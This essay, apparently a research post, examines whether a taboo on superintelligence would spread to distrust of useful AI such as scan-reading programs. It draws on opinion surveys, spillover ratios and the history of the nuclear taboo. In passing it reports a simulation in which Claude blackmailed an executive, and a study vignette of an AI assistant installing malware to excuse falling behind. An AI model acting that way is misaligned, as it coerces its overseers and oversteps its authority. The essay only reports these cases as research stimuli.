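The affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a technology by how they feel about it, could make it harder to hold separate opinions of superintelligence and useful AI. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, tends to rate its risks high and its benefits low, even though a reactor could be both dangerous and very useful. If people have one feeling about everything called AI, an extinction warning could lower their opinion of scan-reading programs without mentioning them. If they feel differently about different uses,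 fear of one needn't affect their opinion of another.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans about 71 short statements on what AI might do within a decade, from making medical diagnoses to perceiving humans as a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 of the statements for risk, benefit and overall value, meaning how positive or negative the prospect seemed.

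| Ratings compared | Correlation across the 71 statements | Correlation across the 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.52 | −0.64 |
| Risk and overall value | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Benefit and overall value | +0.90 | +0.87 |

The correlations across statements are weak evidence of the affect heuristic. Criminals' misuse of AI is risky and does the public no good, so someone judging it without emotion would also rate it high on risk and low on benefit. The correlations across people are more relevant, because they show that participants who thought AI riskier on average also thought it less useful. But some of this pattern must be due to chance, since a participant who happened to draw statements about warfare, criminals and surveillance would have rated AI as riskier and less useful on average than one who drew health and art.

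The same participants also rated different uses of AI very differently. On a scale from −100% to +100%, their average value rating for AI across all 71 statements was −20%, but they rated the prospect of AI improving people's health at +24% and criminals' misuse of it at −66%. Medical diagnosis had the highest benefit rating. A person can therefore be more negative than average about AI in general and still see some uses as good.

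*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging the value of a possible AI development. If those weights describe how people react to new information, a warning that raised both groups' worry by the same amount would lower the public's opinion of AI more than the experts'. The two groups agreed fairly closely about medical diagnosis and disagreed more about AI making legal and political decisions.

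People can hold mixed opinions of AI companies, too. In the May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought the companies wanted power and 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought both.

### Fear, trust and support for restrictions

The 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closer to measuring fear of extinction. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues analyzed answers that 1,099 Americans gave between May and July of that year. They measured perceived risk as average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. They measured trust in AI as average agreement with statements of trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing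 AI.

People who saw more risk trusted AI less (a correlation of −0.43) and were more likely to support slowing AI development (0.60) and banning advanced AI (0.64). The last two correlations were nearly equal. We would expect the link with a ban to be much stronger if these people feared only the most advanced systems, although some respondents may have had advanced AI in mind when they answered the questions about a slowdown.

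The four risk ratings were also closely correlated. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for four ratings is roughly 4r/(1 + 3r), where r is the average correlation between them. Alpha was 0.88, so r was about 0.65. For trust in the four kinds of AI, alpha was 0.90 and r about 0.69. People who trusted game-playing AI also tended to trust chatbots and robots. This is the survey's best evidence that people have a general attitude to AI, although some of the correlation may come from people who would give similar answers to any list of similar statements.

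The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions is weaker evidence that people dislike AI, because some people who like AI also want more rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little about it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

### Which came first, the fear or the dislike?

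None of these correlations shows that fear of extinction makes people dislike AI. People who already dislike AI could simply be more likely to believe the warnings. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 400 dislike AI because of local layoffs. Everyone then reads an extinction warning. It changes no one's opinion of AI, but 240 of the 400 people who dislike AI believe the warning, compared with 180 of the other 600. A poll would then find that 57% of those who fear extinction dislike AI, compared with 28% of those who don't.

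Long-standing suspicion of technology firms or an anxious temperament could produce the same result. The AIMS researchers adjusted for age, income, politics and several other characteristics when they predicted support for restrictions, but that can't establish which opinion came first.

If the whole correlation between risk and trust did arise because fear reduces trust, each extra point of perceived risk would reduce trust by 0.43 points, since the two averages had the same standard deviation (1.62 points). A warning that raised only agreement with the extinction statement, by one point, would raise the four-item average by 0.25 points and lower trust by 0.25 × 0.43, or about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Researchers would need about 3,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Bingaman and colleagues had fewer than 500 per group, and the fall they measured was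 too small to distinguish from chance. A strong correlation in polls is therefore compatible with a weak effect in experiments. But if the warning also raised people's fear of harm to themselves, the country and future generations by a point each, trust would fall by 0.43 points, four times as much.

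## How far would a taboo on superintelligence spread to other AI?

Something can be unpopular without being taboo. Most people dislike parking fines, but cities still issue them. The standard example of a taboo in world politics is the one against using nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) defines it as a belief that using them first is forbidden. Because the taboo is a belief rather than a behavior, a government that doesn't use its bombs only because it fears retaliation isn't obeying it.

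A taboo is stronger than an ordinary rule because it concerns something dangerous and people expect dreadful consequences if anyone breaks it. The nuclear taboo also has a bright line, because even one small nuclear explosion in a war would change the world for everyone. As a taboo hardens, people take it for granted and stop weighing the pros and cons.

Americans did not start out with this belief. About 86% of those surveyed shortly after the Second World War approved of the atomic bombings, and in 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that the whole world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald describes four developments that worked against this acceptance. Protesters put pressure on governments, and in 1950, 500 million people signed a petition to ban the bomb. The Soviet Union campaigned for a ban, partly to deprive the United States of an advantage.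 Some leaders had qualms, including President Truman, who halted the atomic bombing the day after the attack on Nagasaki and later kept the weapons out of the military's custody. Finally, each year without a nuclear attack made using the bomb look more abnormal. A pollster could have measured only the public pressure, not the other three developments.

The public may not even share the nuclear taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews survey experiments on support for nuclear strikes. In one, about an imagined attack on al-Qaeda, Americans showed little sign of being held back by moral rules. In later experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, people preferred conventional weapons but would support nuclear ones that worked better, though less so as civilian deaths rose. Other researchers have found more reluctance when they tell participants about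 the disadvantages of nuclear weapons, so the question remains unsettled. But if the public's scruples are as weak as the first experiments suggest, restraint since 1945 has depended more on officials finding nuclear use unthinkable than on voters finding it so.

A taboo on superintelligence would likewise need officials who won't fund it, scientists who would be ashamed to work on it and companies that wouldn't dare announce it as a goal. Several companies now do announce it. The public doesn't find it unthinkable either. Most Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, yet 67% expected someone to develop it, and only 23% expected technical obstacles or governments to prevent it. Even the campaigners' October 2025 statement falls short of a taboo, because its prohibition is conditional, unlike the taboo on cannibalism.

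### A spillover ratio

One way to measure how much a taboo on superintelligence would spread to ordinary AI is a spillover ratio, which is the change a message causes in an attitude it didn't target, divided by the change it causes in the attitude it did target. A ratio of 0 means the other attitude didn't change, and a ratio of 1 means it changed just as much as the targeted one. The ratio is meaningful only if both attitudes are measured on the same scale and the targeted attitude changes.

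The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used raised AI's perceived capability of causing present harms by 0.18 in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3. They raised its perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25, so the ratio of the first rise to the second was about 0.64 in Study 1 and 0.48 in Study 3. These ratios concern beliefs about what harm AI can do, and a person who decides that AI can spread misinformation may go on using it to translate letters. They therefore don't show that about half of any stigma on superintelligence would spread to other AI. The Study 3 ratio is also very imprecise. The rise of 0.12 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and even without correction its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.22. Dividing those limits by 0.25 gives ratios from 0.08 to 0.88, before allowing for any error in the 0.25.

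*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested the effect of a misdeed instead of a warning. In two preregistered experiments with about 1,400 Americans, some participants read about an AI assistant that installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an AI assistant that followed normal procedure, or about a human assistant who did one or the other. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally. The table compares the results with those for the extinction headlines.

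| Experiment | Targeted belief | Change | Untargeted belief | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | AI can cause existential harm | +0.28 | AI can cause present harms | +0.18 | 0.64 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | AI can cause existential harm | +0.25 | AI can cause present harms | +0.12 | 0.48 |
| Manoli and colleagues, Study 1 | This chatbot would act immorally | +1.90 | Chatbot assistants in general would | +1.19 | 0.63 |
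| Manoli and colleagues, Study 2 | This AI would act immorally | +2.79 | AIs in general would | +1.10 | 0.39 |

When the culprit in Study 2 was human, the ratio for humans in general was only 0.03, so participants did not generalize from one person to all people as they did from one AI to all AIs. The ratio was lower for AIs in general than for chatbots, as we'd expect if people are less suspicious of AIs that are less like the culprit, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

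The ratio also depends heavily on the question. When Manoli and colleagues asked how likely the AIs were to behave well, the ratio was 1.1 in Study 1 and 0.14 in Study 2. So we can't use a ratio from one pair of questions in place of the one that matters most here, the rise in refusals of useful AI divided by the rise in opposition to superintelligence.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came somewhat closer to measuring it. They gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages about AI's dangers, with excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. Afterwards the participants rated AI's effect on society less positively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the ratings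 had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio (called a Bayes factor) that measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. But on six questions about AI replacing people, such as whether participants would want a human doctor or an AI to manage their medical treatment in 10 to 20 years, the data were about seven times more likely if the answers hadn't changed.

These participants' overall opinion of AI worsened, but their views on AI taking over human roles apparently changed little. Distrust seems to have spread only partly, but the evidence is limited. Hou and colleagues compared the same people's answers before and after reading, but not with the answers of people who had read nothing. The blackmail story was about a model people use today, so a lower opinion of today's AI could partly reflect the story itself rather than distrust spreading from superintelligence. The questions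 about losing control of AI also differed before and after reading, so we can't measure how much general opinion changed relative to concern about control.

### What would widen or narrow the spread

People use "AI" for both a program that reads scans and a machine that might end civilization. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people generalize less from one system's mistakes when told that systems differ. In one experiment, 403 participants read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated unemployment benefits in Michigan. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in Arkansas was to make such mistakes. The average was 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. When participants also read that states rely on different contractors and that the algorithms have very little in common, the algorithm's average fell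 to 4.64, not significantly different from the person's 4.45.

In another experiment, the extra suspicion disappeared when a human would check the second algorithm's work, but knowing more about algorithms did not protect people from overgeneralizing. This suggests that campaigners could narrow the spread by saying plainly that a scan-reading program is different from superintelligence, especially if a radiologist makes the final decision. Tannenwald describes putting something in a separate category as a first step in stigmatizing it. The United Nations did this for nuclear weapons in 1948 by defining "weapons of mass destruction". Campaigners already have the separate word "superintelligence", but it only helps if journalists and politicians use it too.

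A separate word is also less useful if nobody can say exactly what it covers. The nuclear taboo spread very widely within its category, to small battlefield weapons as well as city-destroying bombs, but it had a clear edge because everyone could tell a nuclear explosion from a conventional one. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence only by what it can do, and a regulator who waits to see that has waited too long. One commenter on the essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* objected that "doing AI" is a much vaguer category than using human stem cells. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.)

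Campaigners may need to forbid some AI that falls short of superintelligence. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. If those researchers are right, a safe limit might have to rule out expert-level AI as well, even for diagnosing patients. Some of the taboo's spread would then be deliberate. A program that only reads scans would be easy to exempt, but the general-purpose assistant that Ruth uses for her letters would be harder, because each new version comes a little closer to the limit.

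Daily experience of a useful AI product probably protects that product from a taboo. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 40% of people who accepted the development of expert-level AI under current conditions used AI tools every day, while 30% of those who opposed it had never used any. This doesn't show that use changes minds, because enthusiasts use AI more anyway. In some polls, Americans' opinion of AI worsened while they were using it more, so experience seems to do more to keep people using AI than to protect its reputation. If that's right, a taboo would do least damage to chatbots and most to uses that few people have tried, such as AI help in a hospital, where patients can judge it only by AI's general reputation.

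Who gives the warning could matter too, though researchers don't seem to have tested how it affects spillover. When the head of an AI company says that his industry may kill everyone, a listener may conclude that the company is reckless and stop trusting its chatbot. A professor who gives the same warning has no product for the listener to distrust. University researchers were among the people respondents trusted most for guidance on AI safety, though one in five respondents trusted nobody. Warnings from people across the political spectrum could also keep the taboo from becoming partisan. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, among the supporters of the October 2025 statement.

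Campaigners can also praise the AI they don't want to forbid. The October 2025 statement begins by saying that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" before turning to superintelligence. The experiments by Longoni and colleagues give some reason to think this distinction helps, but people who only saw headlines about the statement wouldn't have seen it. The Future of Life Institute could easily test its wording by showing half of a sample the full statement and the other half a version without the first sentence, then asking everyone about AI in hospitals.

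Suspicion did spread to useful products in the cases of genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Many opponents of modified crops objected to the technique itself, so they distrusted even rice engineered to supply vitamin A. Suspicion of nuclear weapons spread only partly to nuclear power. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favored nuclear energy and 37% opposed it in 1994, that they were evenly divided in 2001, and that 35% opposed it in 2025. More people opposed having a nuclear plant in their own area, 63% in 2001 and 53% in March 2026 (Gallup, 2026). That same month, 71% opposed a local AI data center (Fortune, 2026). Suspicion of nuclear power can also fade while the taboo on the bomb remains. Pew Research Center found that support for more nuclear power rose 16 points between 2020 and 2025, to 59%. But the comparison with AI fails in important ways. The bomb was not the only reason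 people distrusted nuclear power, since support also fell sharply after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes*. Chatbot users also notice a benefit from the technology itself, which shoppers and electricity customers rarely do, and this should make people slower to reject AI. However, suspicion of superintelligence may spread to chatbots more easily than suspicion of the bomb spread to power plants, because a power plant can't become a bomb, while a company might well reach superintelligence by improving the model behind its chatbot.

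### Would wider distrust be a bad thing?

If fear keeps people from using AI, as Jensen Huang worries, some of them will miss out on its benefits. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people who overgeneralize from one algorithm's failure may become less willing to apply for public benefits. The harm from a taboo would depend on the spillover ratio. Suppose a campaign persuades an extra 20% of American adults that nobody should ever build superintelligence. If the ratio for refusing AI help with a medical scan were 0.1, another 2% of adults would refuse, or about 5 million people. If it were 0.5, another 10% would, or about 27 million. Some of those who refused would presumably get a worse diagnosis.

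Another objection, from Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, is that the 2025 statement would stifle open research in democratic countries and leave superintelligence to people who ignore the law, when a benevolent superintelligence might be the best defense against a hostile one. This objection is to the prohibition itself, so it would be just as strong if the taboo didn't spread at all.

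Campaigners have their own reason to avoid a broad taboo. About half of American adults use chatbots. If the taboo covered chatbots too, these people would keep breaking it, see nothing terrible happen, and learn that they could ignore it. The nuclear taboo doesn't have this problem, because hardly anyone is in a position to use a nuclear weapon.

Supporters of a prohibition generally think it can stay narrow. Des Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, makes a similar appeal to national interest on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. This argument works only if the ban is narrow, because every government has an interest in AI that finds tumors or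 predicts floods. Nuclear technology offers some support for their view. Tannenwald notes that many countries without nuclear weapons oppose them yet remain interested in nuclear power, so officials, at least, can distinguish between a weapon and a useful technology related to it.

The public may find it harder to separate superintelligence from other AI. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues that a backlash wouldn't have to create stigma from scratch, because two centuries of stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator* have already prepared people for it. If so, an extinction warning may stir up fear of intelligent machines in general, and campaigners may not be able to confine that fear to superintelligence. The experiments on benefit calculations don't settle whether they could, because a miscalculated payment is far less frightening than extinction. A careful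 explanation that algorithms differ might stop distrust from spreading after a payment error but fail to do so after an extinction warning.

Others would welcome wider distrust for reasons unrelated to extinction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, though he thinks the attempt can still do damage. Nathan Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, proposes taboos on ordinary uses of AI. He would make it embarrassing to promote a project with fewer than two provably human participants, and he opposes requiring workers or students to automate what they do. Many people also have doubts about ordinary AI. In July 2026, before Jacob Coxon's resignation, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. The Annenberg Public Policy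 Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that the share of people opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% later in the year.

People may well have good reasons to distrust some uses of AI, but those reasons don't justify distrust that spreads from a warning about superintelligence. If an employer forces its staff to use a chatbot that makes their work worse, they have a reason to object to the chatbot whether or not superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who distrusts AI only because they associate it with superintelligence has no such reason, and is as likely to reject a program that checks mammograms. Schneider's objection to forced automation is more selective, because a radiologist could still choose to ask a machine for a second opinion.
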